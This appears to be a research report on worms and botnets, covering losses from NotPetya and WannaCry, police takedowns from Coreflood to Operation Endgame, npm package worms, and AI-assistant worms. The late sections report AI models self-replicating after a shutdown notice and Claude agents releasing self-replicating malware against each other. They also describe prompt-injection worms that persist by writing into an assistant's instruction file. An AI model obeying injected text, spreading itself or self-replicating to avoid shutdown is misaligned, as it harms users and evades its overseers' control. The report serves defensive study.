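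Dollar losses are also a poor measure of who suffered most. Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that Ukraine took 80 per cent of the damage. That may be roughly true of infected computers, but not of dollar losses, since eight foreign companies alone reported more than three times the Ukrainian minister's figure. Incomes in Ukraine were so much lower that the same dollar loss did more harm there.

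There is even less evidence on the cost of WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti estimate it at about $1 billion by scaling up the costs to English hospitals, and they set an upper limit of about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. The first method depends heavily on its starting figure. If the whole world economy had suffered in proportion to the health service, the lowest and highest published costs for the service would imply worldwide totals of $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

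### How much worse 2017 could have been

Besides WannaCry without its kill switch, Halstead and Righetti consider what would have happened if NotPetya had spread as freely in other countries as it did in Ukraine. A loss of 0.5 per cent of world GDP would have been $408 billion. A second estimate starts from a Ukrainian official's statement that the worm had put about 5 per cent of the country's computers beyond repair. The same share worldwide would be 100 million computers, which would cost $50 billion to replace at $500 each, although Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion. Neither method is reliable, because both depend on quick guesses by Ukrainian officials.

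They compare these results with the Lloyd's scenario of a worm spread by email. In its two more severe versions, the worm spreads inside a company and then emails itself to the contacts it finds.

| Lloyd's scenario | Companies infected | Computers encrypted (approximate) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: affects 43 per cent of devices | 250,000 | 30 million | $85 billion |
| S2: affects 97 per cent of devices | 501,000 | 60 million | $159 billion |
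| X1: as S2, but also deletes backups | 613,000 | 73 million | $193 billion |

From all this Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions of the 2017 worms could have done damage of the order of $100 billion. There are several reasons to think this too high:

- Defenders would have disconnected and patched machines as the worm spread.
- Damage does not grow in step with infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less.
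- WannaCry could infect only about 20 per cent of the world's computers, fewer than half as many as the mildest Lloyd's scenario assumes. Reducing that scenario's loss in proportion gives about $40 billion.
- Lloyd's does not fully explain how it calculated the lost revenue, which makes up most of the total.

Some of Lloyd's assumptions, however, lower its damage estimate. Its worm spreads by email and needs somebody to open it, which WannaCry did not require. Lloyd's also assumes that the worm infects about 15 per cent of the computers in a typical affected company, whereas NotPetya infected 90 per cent at one Ukrainian bank and 70 per cent at the post office. On balance, a worst case in the tens of billions seems better supported than one in the hundreds of billions.

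Windows 10 resisted both worms much better than older versions did, and companies now have better tools for spotting unusual network traffic. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat $10 billion and $150 billion as rough lower and upper limits on the cost of a major worm today.

### A worm that destroyed its own hosts

Conficker and the harmless copies of WannaCry lasted because the computers they infected kept working. NotPetya's copies tried to spread, then encrypted the files and restarted the computer. A computer that no longer worked could not infect others, so the worm disabled the hosts it needed and stopped spreading.

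Defenders therefore had no botnet to take down and no sinkhole to maintain, but stopping the spread did not restore the machines already lost. According to the Ukrainian official, about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day, and half of them could not be repaired. Six weeks later TNT, FedEx's European delivery business, was still doing some of its work by hand.

The companies that NotPetya hit also lost some of their customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that within six months these customers had formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms had. The following year, the affected customers were more likely to stop buying from the companies that had been hit.

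## Emotet and police takedowns, 2011 to 2026

Unlike NotPetya, most criminal malware leaves a working botnet behind, and police have spent much of the past 15 years trying to take control of infected computers away from the botnets' operators. At first police mostly cut the command channel and left owners to clean their own computers, which many never did, as with Conficker. In 2011 authorities began to remove malware themselves, and by 2019 they were doing so without asking the owners first.

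### Coreflood and the consent form

Coreflood stole banking passwords. By 2008 it had infected about 378,000 PCs, including some in hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). In April 2011 US prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed operators. The court let the prosecutors seize 29 domain names used to control the botnet. It also let them set up a substitute server and send infected computers a command to stop running Coreflood, which no American court had allowed before.

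Prosecutors relied on laws that let a civil court order an end to ongoing fraud and illegal interception of communications, even if nobody has been able to arrest the culprits. They used the same powers against GameOver Zeus three years later.

The command worked because Coreflood, unlike Conficker, did not check who sent its commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) attributes the missing check to the botnet's age. The effect was temporary because Coreflood started again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the substitute server had to repeat the command each time.

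The Justice Department argued in its *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that the pause was still useful. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could catch up with its latest version. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate without losing more data.

Within ten days, daily contacts from infected computers in the United States fell by nearly 90 per cent. Contacts from abroad fell by more than 75 per cent, although the FBI sent no stop command there. If the foreign computers are a fair comparison, something other than the stop command caused most of the American decline, probably the antivirus updates. The department acknowledged that contacts are only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, because one computer may restart several times a day and another not at all.

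The FBI uninstalled Coreflood only from computers whose owners had signed a consent form. Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011) reports that it had done so on 19,000 computers by June. An FBI agent told the court that it would be very difficult to reach every owner and obtain consent, according to eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs*. No arrests or revival of the botnet have been reported.

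### Retadup and 850,000 computers

Eight years later, French police removed malware from computers without their owners' consent. The malware was Retadup, a worm that by 2019 mainly used infected Windows computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a design flaw that let anyone who controlled the worm's command server make every copy that contacted it delete itself. Most of the command servers were in France, so the researchers went to the Gendarmerie.

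SecurityWeek's *Avast, French Police Remove Retadup Malware From 850,000 PCs* reports that police obtained a copy of the server from the hosting company. The copy showed more than 850,000 infected computers. More than 85 per cent of them had no antivirus software beyond what came with Windows. In July, after prosecutors approved, police replaced the server with one that Avast had prepared. Each infected computer that contacted the new server for commands received a reply that made Retadup destroy itself. The FBI helped to take down the servers in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control.

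This was about 45 times as many computers as the FBI had cleaned with consent forms. The people who benefited were the least likely to have cleaned their own machines. But the legal authority was a French prosecutor's approval to take over a server in France, and most of the computers were in Latin America, with the most in Peru, followed by Venezuela. Neither Avast nor SecurityWeek mentions any approval from those countries. Avast traced the probable author to a Twitter account that had boasted about the worm, but nobody reported an arrest.

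### One warrant for many districts

American police needed a different legal basis to search computers across the country. Under the old rules of criminal procedure, judges could generally approve searches only within their own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) quotes the Justice Department's complaint that a large botnet might require warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, which it called "impossible as a practical matter".

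Since a 2016 amendment to Rule 41, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers anywhere in the United States if the computers are in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, and have done so by posting notices on the FBI website or asking internet providers to pass on a message. A judge can let them delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days, to avoid warning the malware's operators.

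In 2017, the FBI used the new rule to divert computers infected by the peer-to-peer botnet Kelihos to a sinkhole. In its operation against Cyclops Blink, a botnet that prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, the FBI removed malware only from the devices that relayed commands and did not access the rest.

### How Emotet became a service

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Its operators later sold access to the computers they had infected so that customers could install other malware. Police call a program used this way a loader. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) includes the operators of TrickBot, which also began as a banking trojan, and of the Ryuk ransomware among those who benefited from Emotet. Sophos lists ten families of malware that often followed an Emotet infection, including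 Qakbot.

Emotet spread mainly through automated emails that imitated invoices, delivery notices or information about COVID-19. The emails carried or linked to a Word document, and Emotet installed itself if the recipient opened the document and allowed its macros, small programs stored in the file, to run. Once it had infected a few computers in an organisation, it spread by itself to others on the same network. It also kept altering its own code, which made it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. In 2017 it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused losses of more than $1.4 million.

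Unlike GameOver Zeus, Emotet did not rely on infected machines to pass orders to each other. The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes three tiers of servers:

- The first tier consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners knew nothing about it. Every infected computer had a list of dozens of them and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes.
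- The second tier, which the operators rented, passed encrypted messages between the first tier and the third.
- The third tier, also rented, held the control panels from which the operators sent out updates and customers' malware.

Losing a first-tier server did little to disrupt Emotet, since infected computers tried the next one. The operators also split Emotet into three botnets, which researchers called epochs, each with its own servers and encryption keys. Anyone who wanted to shut Emotet down had to reach the deepest servers of all three.

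### The seizure of January 2021

Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada and the United States took down Emotet in the last week of January 2021. Emotet had several hundred servers around the world, and investigators in some countries gained access to second- and third-tier machines.

Infected computers regularly downloaded new versions of Emotet, so police then replaced the update file on the server with one of their own. The police file changed the encryption keys and replaced the operators' list of servers with a list of police servers, so the operators could no longer reach the computers. It did not remove any password stealer or ransomware that Emotet had already installed.

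Although a foreign police force had replaced the file on a server outside the United States, the FBI obtained a series of warrants under the amended Rule 41 "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court considered the replacement a joint operation. The warrants barred agents from collecting the content of communications.

The servers' records from April 2020 to 22 January 2021 contained the addresses of about 1.6 million apparently infected computers. Addresses collected over nearly ten months overstate the number of machines, as they did with Code Red. The FBI thought that more than 45,000 computers in the United States were still infected, but only about 2,000 had downloaded the police file by 19 February. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file, and double-counted addresses probably also explain part of the gap.

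Ukrainian police identified two suspects and raided a home, as OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports, but the botnet's leaders remained free.

On 25 April 2021, a date set in advance, the file from the German federal police deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet. This removed Emotet from every computer that had received the file and was switched on. The three-month wait gave administrators time to look for other malware Emotet had installed. With one download, police had first cut computers off from Emotet's operators and then removed the malware, without the owners having to do anything. The FBI's application describes only the first step.

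### The return through TrickBot

On 14 November 2021, ten months after the seizure and less than seven months after the removal, the German security company G DATA saw TrickBot downloading a new version of Emotet onto computers that TrickBot had infected. These were the new botnet's first computers. TrickBot's operators had once paid for access to computers infected by Emotet. Emotet's operators now had new servers and new keys, and nothing suggests that they recovered any machine from the old botnet.

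TrickBot could do this because an earlier operation against it had failed. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an order from a court in Virginia, partly by arguing that TrickBot's developers had infringed the copyright in its code. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 94 per cent of TrickBot's main servers. US Cyber Command was reportedly interfering with the botnet separately. But nobody removed TrickBot from the more than one million computers it had infected since 2016, and its operators rented new servers within weeks. In 2021 authorities arrested two of its developers, who later went to prison in the United States. The others retired the program in early 2022.

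By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers in the revived Emotet botnet. The earlier count of 1.6 million covered a different period and used a different method, but the new botnet was almost certainly much smaller. Its email campaigns dwindled in 2023, after Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet.

### Qakbot

In August 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot, another old banking trojan that had become a loader for ransomware gangs. It got into Qakbot's servers and found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It diverted these computers to its own servers and had them download an uninstaller, without the three-month wait that followed the Emotet takeover. Agents again used warrants under Rule 41, and police in six European countries took part.

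The Qakbot takedown led to no arrests. In December, less than four months later, Microsoft found Qakbot in a new but small email campaign. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged a Russian, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the group behind Qakbot. They said he and his associates kept attacking companies by other methods after losing the botnet.

### PlugX, a worm its operators had abandoned

PlugX is a program for controlling computers remotely, and hackers working for the Chinese government have used it for many years. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda made a version that copied itself to USB drives. It spread so widely that the operators probably could no longer manage it, and SecurityWeek reports that they seem to have abandoned the server they used to control it.

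Copies of the PlugX worm kept trying to contact the address of their command server. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the French security company Sekoia took over that address in September 2023 for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months. PlugX did not verify who was answering, so anyone else who took over the address could have controlled the infected computers.

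Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the PlugX worm. The first was a single command that made the worm delete itself, but infected USB drives stayed infected and could reinfect the computer. The second was a small program that removed the worm and also cleaned any USB drive plugged in at the time. This program had to move the user's files and delete data, which the researchers called "very intrusive". Most of the clean-up used the first method.

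Sekoia did not want to decide alone to alter thousands of computers, and The Record reports that the company worried about the legal consequences, so it let each government decide for its own networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removal, and ten carried it out under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor. The portal sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 to each. Some addresses must have had several computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a drive.

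In the United States, the FBI tested the delete command and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. The Justice Department said the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The department notified the owners through their internet providers. Together the campaigns reached at most about 10,000 addresses or computers, roughly a tenth of those that had been contacting the server each day.

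### Objections to altering private computers

Most owners in these cases learned that police had changed something on their computers only afterward, if at all. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched, but one warrant may now cover thousands of computers whose owners the FBI cannot identify until internet providers look them up.

Readers of Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) disagreed about whether the intrusion was justified. One thought that only an emergency could justify it, and that malware which had been active for years was not an emergency. Another replied that the alternative under discussion, disconnecting the customer, would cut off every device in the home and leave the computer infected. This is a persuasive argument against disconnection, but it does not answer the objection that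 police could have asked owners first, as they did with Coreflood. Asking had limited reach, however, covering 19,000 computers in a botnet of hundreds of thousands.

A second worry is that a repair could do damage, as Welchia's did. No damage has come to light from the Coreflood, Retadup, Emotet, Qakbot or PlugX operations, although the main sources for this are the agencies and companies that ran them. They also took precautions that Welchia's author could not. They tested their commands, sent them only to computers that had made contact, and could stop at any time. The computers were mostly ordinary PCs, and the same commands might be much riskier on the old factory machines where Conficker survives.

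Removing one program can also give owners false confidence, because the flaw or habit that let it in remains, and so may any other malware it installed. This is a reason to notify owners properly, but notifying them through internet providers worked poorly with Conficker.

Jurisdiction is the hardest objection to removing malware remotely. Retadup was made to delete itself on computers in countries that had no evident say in the decision. The PlugX portal is a better model, but at least two thirds of the countries that asked for data did not use it to remove any infections. A government that respects borders will therefore leave much of a botnet in place.

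### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, European and American police have run a series of campaigns called Operation Endgame against loaders and related services. The first led to four arrests and took down more than 100 servers belonging to several loaders. In May 2025 authorities took down another 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). The targets included Qakbot, TrickBot and the banking trojan DanaBot. In November 2025 police arrested one suspect and dismantled services that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that DanaBot had already resurfaced, six months after its takedown.

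Endgame targets several suppliers at once so that criminals, who now buy their tools from specialists, have fewer substitutes. In June 2026 the targets included Amadey, which breaks into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports 326 servers and 142 domains.

The latest action, which Europol announced on 12 November 2026, targeted StealC again, along with Gootloader and CastleRAT, a tool for controlling computers remotely. Police in nine countries took down 235 servers and 257 domains, as Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and led to losses of about $28.8 million. Police also cleaned 681 hacked websites that were spreading it. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen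 onschadelijk* (2026) mentions investigative action against the main Gootloader suspect but no arrest.

The Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since June. They say 102 have been taken down, or about five a week, and that their own force took down 80 of them.

### Whether takedowns only buy time

Security researchers often say that takedowns only buy time. The record is more mixed.

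| Target | Computers affected | Arrests | Time until it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | 378,000 by 2008; 19,000 cleaned with consent | None reported | No known return |
| Retadup, 2019 | 850,000 | None reported | No known return |
| TrickBot, 2020 | More than 1 million since 2016 | Two developers, in 2021 | Weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million addresses | Two suspects identified, leaders free | 10 months |
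| Qakbot, 2023 | 700,000 | None; alleged leader charged in 2025 | Under 4 months, on a small scale |
| PlugX worm, 2024–25 | About 10,000 cleaned of 90,000 to 100,000 active | None | Operators had already left; uncleaned copies remain |
| Operation Endgame, from 2024 | Hundreds of thousands in November 2025 alone | Four in 2024, one in November 2025 | DanaBot 6 months, StealC under 5 |

The claim fits the services that other criminals paid for. Their operators had income, staff and partners, and a takedown that left these in place allowed them to start again, as the early Kelihos takedowns had. Emotet is the clearest case, because police removed the program itself from the computers they reached and the operators then infected others.

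PlugX and Coreflood are weak evidence that takedowns can have lasting success, because PlugX had no operators left and Coreflood was already old. Retadup is better evidence, since its operators were still making money when they lost 850,000 computers in a few days. But they may have been only one or two people with no allied botnet to rebuild from.

Arrests do not explain the pattern well either. Retadup stayed down without any arrests, while TrickBot kept operating for months after two. Kelihos did end with an arrest, but the person arrested was the man who ran it.

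A temporary takedown can still be useful. Emotet's customers lost their main supplier for ten months, and the version that came back was smaller. Nobody has measured how many ransomware attacks this prevented, and some customers will have moved to other loaders, which is why Operation Endgame targets several loaders at once. Computers that police have already cleaned also stay clean when the malware returns, unless their owners open another infected attachment.

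Removal was possible only because police held the servers or the malware's developers had made mistakes. Neither was true of the Sality botnet in 2012, when it resisted sinkholing better than any other peer-to-peer network. On 31 August 2026 a US-led operation diverted its traffic to sinkholes, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). At its peak, the botnet had given its operator access to as many as a million machines. It is too early to know whether the sinkholes will keep working.

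## Worms in software packages and AI assistants, 2024 to 2026

NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to accounting software they trusted. Newer worms use the same kind of trust to spread from each victim to the next. Some travel in ready-made code that programmers install in their own software. Others, built by researchers in laboratories, are text that AI assistants obey and pass on. These worms mostly don't need a software flaw on the machines they infect, so patching those machines would not stop them.

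### Shai-Hulud

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of code that other people publish and maintain. JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, a public registry run by GitHub. Installing a package can automatically run a script that its publisher included.

The Shai-Hulud worm exploited this in September 2025. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), describes how it spread. The worm searched a developer's computer for credentials, such as passwords and the tokens that programs use in place of passwords. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added its code to other packages and published the infected versions, which could infect anyone who installed them.

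Somebody still had to install a package, much as somebody had to open an infected email attachment. The emails came from strangers or looked odd, but these packages came from publishers whose code the victims already used. Many packages are also installed on build servers, which assemble software without anyone watching. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), the worm reached packages published by CrowdStrike, the security company that had cut off Kelihos in 2013.

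GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describes how the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Moore and colleagues had simulated this kind of content filtering in 2003, but their version needed the 40 largest internet providers to take part. GitHub could filter every infected package itself because they all had to pass through npm.

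It is unclear how long containment took. GitHub announced the removals on 22 September, according to Decipher's *github aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025), but a week later the CERT Coordination Center wrote that the number of affected packages was still growing. The counts also differed, with CISA reporting more than 500 packages on 23 September and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reporting more than 180, perhaps from an earlier tally.

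CISA urged organisations to check which packages they used, return to versions released before 16 September and replace all developer credentials immediately. This guidance was advisory, as CERT's had been in 1988.

### The outbreaks of 2026

Shai-Hulud returned in November 2025 and again from April 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes several of the 2026 waves to a group called TeamPCP. The largest came in May and August.

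| Start of wave | Infected packages | Speed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | More than 500 | Days | GitHub removed the packages and filtered uploads |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 by the end of the day | First 84 infected versions in six minutes | Outsiders noticed in about 20 minutes; npm took about four and a half hours to remove the first 84 |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | About an hour | npm cancelled many publishing tokens the same day |
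| 4 August 2026 (ChainDrop) | 444 | Under four hours | Removals began after about an hour; some infected versions were still available after eight |

Defenders were lucky in the first May wave. InfoQ's *tanstack supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware accidentally broke tests in TanStack, the first project it attacked, and that TanStack thought the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for far longer.

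On 12 May somebody published the worm's source code on GitHub. GitHub removed it, but other people could already have copied it, so stopping one group was no longer enough to stop the worm. A variant called Miasma infected at least 32 Red Hat packages on 1 June, and Unit 42 could not say who was behind it. The teams at MIT and Berkeley that decompiled the Morris worm had kept their code private to prevent this kind of reuse.

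The attackers also got around trusted publishing, a defence GitHub had recommended in which projects' release systems publish packages directly, without stored publishing passwords. These packages carry a signed certificate recording how they were built. In the first May wave and again in August, attackers used the projects' own release systems, so the infected packages had genuine certificates. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, explains that the certificate proves which code went into a package but not that anyone authorised it.

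ChainDrop began when attackers took over the GitHub account of the programmer who maintains keyv, a popular storage library. They published 11 infected packages, and the worm spread to 433 more by itself. About two thirds of those belonged to three groups of packages (141, 78 and 74), so the total reflects how many packages a few victims could publish more than how many people the worm reached.

The two billion monthly installs in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measure the packages' normal popularity, not the number of infections. The infected version of keyv was the default for about 100 minutes. At keyv's usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, people and build servers would have downloaded the package about 1.5 million times in that period. Many of those downloads would have been of an older, clean version, because projects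 often specify which versions they accept. Nobody seems to have counted the infected computers.

### Deleting packages and cleaning computers

Removing a package from npm protects people who have not installed it yet, but it doesn't remove the worm from infected computers or make the stolen credentials useless. Replacing the credentials can also be dangerous, because the worm of 11 May left behind a program that deleted the user's files if the stolen GitHub token stopped working. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports the same trap in a variant that infected another package on 8 October. Victims therefore have to remove that program before cancelling the token, and following CISA's 2025 advice to replace credentials immediately could now destroy data.

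Some companies also use their own packages internally. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia has seen victims whose rebuilt systems could be reinfected by those packages. Conficker's victims could likewise be reinfected from USB drives.

ChainDrop's operators kept the address of their command server on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Infected computers looked up the address there, so seizing one domain would not have cut them off permanently.

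GitHub has concentrated on making the next wave harder to start. In July 2026 it described several changed defaults. Version 12 of npm's software runs install scripts only if the user approves them, and GitHub's automatic update service waits three days before suggesting a new version, except for security fixes. That wait would have kept out almost all of ChainDrop's infected versions, because npm removed most of them within hours, but it protects only projects that use the service.

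GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that, from about January 2027, tokens that skip the second login step will no longer be able to publish a package until a person approves it. A worm that relies on stolen tokens would then need someone to approve each package it tried to publish. The change would not have stopped ChainDrop's first 11 packages, which went out through trusted publishing.

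GitHub's filter is also imperfect. In September 2026, a version of the worm that researchers had already documented reappeared after 111 days in four package releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it got past npm's malware scanning.

### Worms made of text

An AI assistant built on a language model reads its owner's instructions, incoming messages and web pages as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in an email, and the assistant may follow it as if it came from its owner. This is called prompt injection. If the instruction tells the assistant to copy the text into the messages it sends, other assistants will read it too, and the text spreads like a worm.

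In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. The assistants looked up old emails when writing replies, so the contents of an infected email could end up in later replies. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant. It stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the infected email.

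Zhang and colleagues first released their own worm as ClawWorm in March 2026. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source program with more than 40,000 active copies that lets an AI model run commands, edit files and chat on messaging services. OpenClaw reads a file of standing instructions whenever it starts. The worm's message caused the assistant to add the worm's text to this file, so the assistant followed it after every restart and passed it on in group chats.

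The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five AI models, using three ways to spread and three payloads. A trial succeeded only if the worm wrote itself into the file, ran its payload after a restart and then passed itself on. The success rate was 63 per cent overall, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. The worm could try each assistant three times, and the average success rate across the models was only 46 per cent on the first attempt.

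| How the worm spread | Success rate | Average length of chain (maximum 5) | Who could remove the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending an infected add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace | 82% | 4.8 assistants | The marketplace |
| Sending a link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | The page's host |
| Copying its text into a message | 55% | 3.0 | Nobody |

The third method faded because each assistant reworded the text slightly, making the instructions vaguer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the worm could take over at least 95 per cent of OpenClaw assistants if each one met five others per round and owners cleaned 5 per cent of infected assistants per round. If owners cleaned half of them each round, 37 to 58 per cent would remain infected, depending on the model. These figures come from an epidemic model and depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per round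 and half of infected assistants cleaned, the worm would die out. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread in practice, because people reading the chats might notice the strange requests.

Written warnings in the assistant's instructions were a weak defence, because the worm's text sat in the same file and the assistant gave both equal weight. The most specific warnings cut the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent on four of the models. Blocking system commands stopped the payload but not the spread, much as the altered copies of WannaCry kept spreading without encrypting anything.

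Only a sandbox, which confines the assistant's actions to a temporary space, stopped the worm completely, because any change to the instruction file disappeared when the session ended. OpenClaw already had this option, but none of the 82 configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read on GitHub enabled it. The share of users with a sandbox is uncertain, because only 14 files in the collection came from active installations and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

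### Text that survives rewording

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes an automated search for wording that keeps its effect when an assistant summarises or paraphrases it. AgentWorm had been limited because its copied text could lose its effect when reworded. Zha and Wang tested their method on three open-source assistant programs, which they did not name because the developers were still fixing the problem.

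Zha and Wang's worm hid in files that the assistants reread on a schedule, for example to check for unfinished tasks. After the first message, it spread without any human action. It passed through three assistants in each program, and also through a chain of different programs that shared a messaging service. It succeeded every time with the two models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence about other models, and they left a broader evaluation for a later version of the paper.

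Restricting the assistant's permissions only partly helped. The worm could not spread if the assistant lacked permission to send messages, and it could not persist if the assistant lacked permission to write files. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the assistant from doing useful work.

Zha and Wang's own defence tracks where text came from rather than judging whether it is malicious. The assistant cannot reload a file after untrusted text has gone into it, and once it has read untrusted text it cannot take risky actions such as messaging other assistants. They prove that this stops the worm if the software labels all untrusted text correctly and checks every read. The defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three programs. They report that ordinary work continued, but the defence may be much more disruptive in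 an email assistant than in their tests, because the assistant's ordinary work often consists of reading strangers' messages and replying to them.

Morris II, AgentWorm and Zha and Wang's worm spread only in tests. Package worms have used AI assistants outside tests. ChainDrop planted settings in infected projects so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, would run the worm when a developer started a session there. The settings used an ordinary automatic command, so the worm did not have to manipulate the model.

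### What one operator can do

The Conficker Working Group needed more than 100 registries to block domain names, and nobody could delete the worm from its victims' computers. GitHub, by contrast, could remove every infected package from npm without asking anyone. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that on 19 May 2026 npm also cancelled every token that could publish packages without a second login step, stolen or not. No one had to persuade thousands of owners to act, though some projects' automatic publishing stopped working until they replaced their tokens.

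This power has limited each outbreak but has not prevented new ones, because npm acts after an infected package appears and the worm needs only minutes to publish the next one. ChainDrop spread to more than 400 packages before npm caught up with it.

Infected add-ons were the most successful route in the AgentWorm tests, and they are also the route a single operator could do most to block. OpenClaw's marketplace could delete an infected add-on, as npm deletes packages, although assistants that had already installed it would stay infected. A worm that spreads as copied text has no central copy to delete, since each copy sits in a file on its owner's computer and may be worded differently.

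OpenClaw's developers could make the sandbox the default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Each owner would still have to install the new version, because the program runs on owners' own machines. Some would probably turn the sandbox off, because it also discards file changes that they want the assistant to make.

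## Worms that devise their own attacks, 2025 to 2026

The text worms that spread between AI assistants used the assistants' models as carriers. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether a model can act as the attacker by breaking into a computer, installing a copy of an AI model there and having that copy attack the next computer. A program that does this is called an adaptive worm.

Most of these experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on servers they control, so they can cut off a user who misuses one, but nobody can cut off a user who is running a downloaded model.

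### Copying without breaking in

The first tests covered only parts of self-replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute broke it down into smaller tasks, called RepliBench, and tested seven leading models on them. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies on the computers they obtained and to keep their access to them. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

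In March 2025 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported, in *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves from start to finish. One of the systems, built on a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but the researchers had already given it access to the machine it was copying itself to.

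A LessWrong review, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the task in an earlier Fudan paper, from December 2024, "rather trivial" because the model only had to copy a running program to another place in about 30 steps, using skills that language models were known to have. The reviewer also criticized the small number of trials, but accepted that the systems had copied themselves and recovered from errors. The March study covered many more systems, but it still did not test whether they could break into other machines, which is the defining feature of a worm.

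A model that can copy itself may not try to do so unprompted. The Fudan team also ran a test in which nobody told the system to copy itself. Another LessWrong post, *Self replication AI already can do it*, describes how the researchers left a file on the system announcing that the old version would be permanently shut down. Anthropic later saw something similar without any threat of shutdown when it gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting goals for rewriting a shared piece of software. The copies released self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. By contrast, the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations. In all the experiments described below, the researchers told the models to spread.

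### Breaking in and copying

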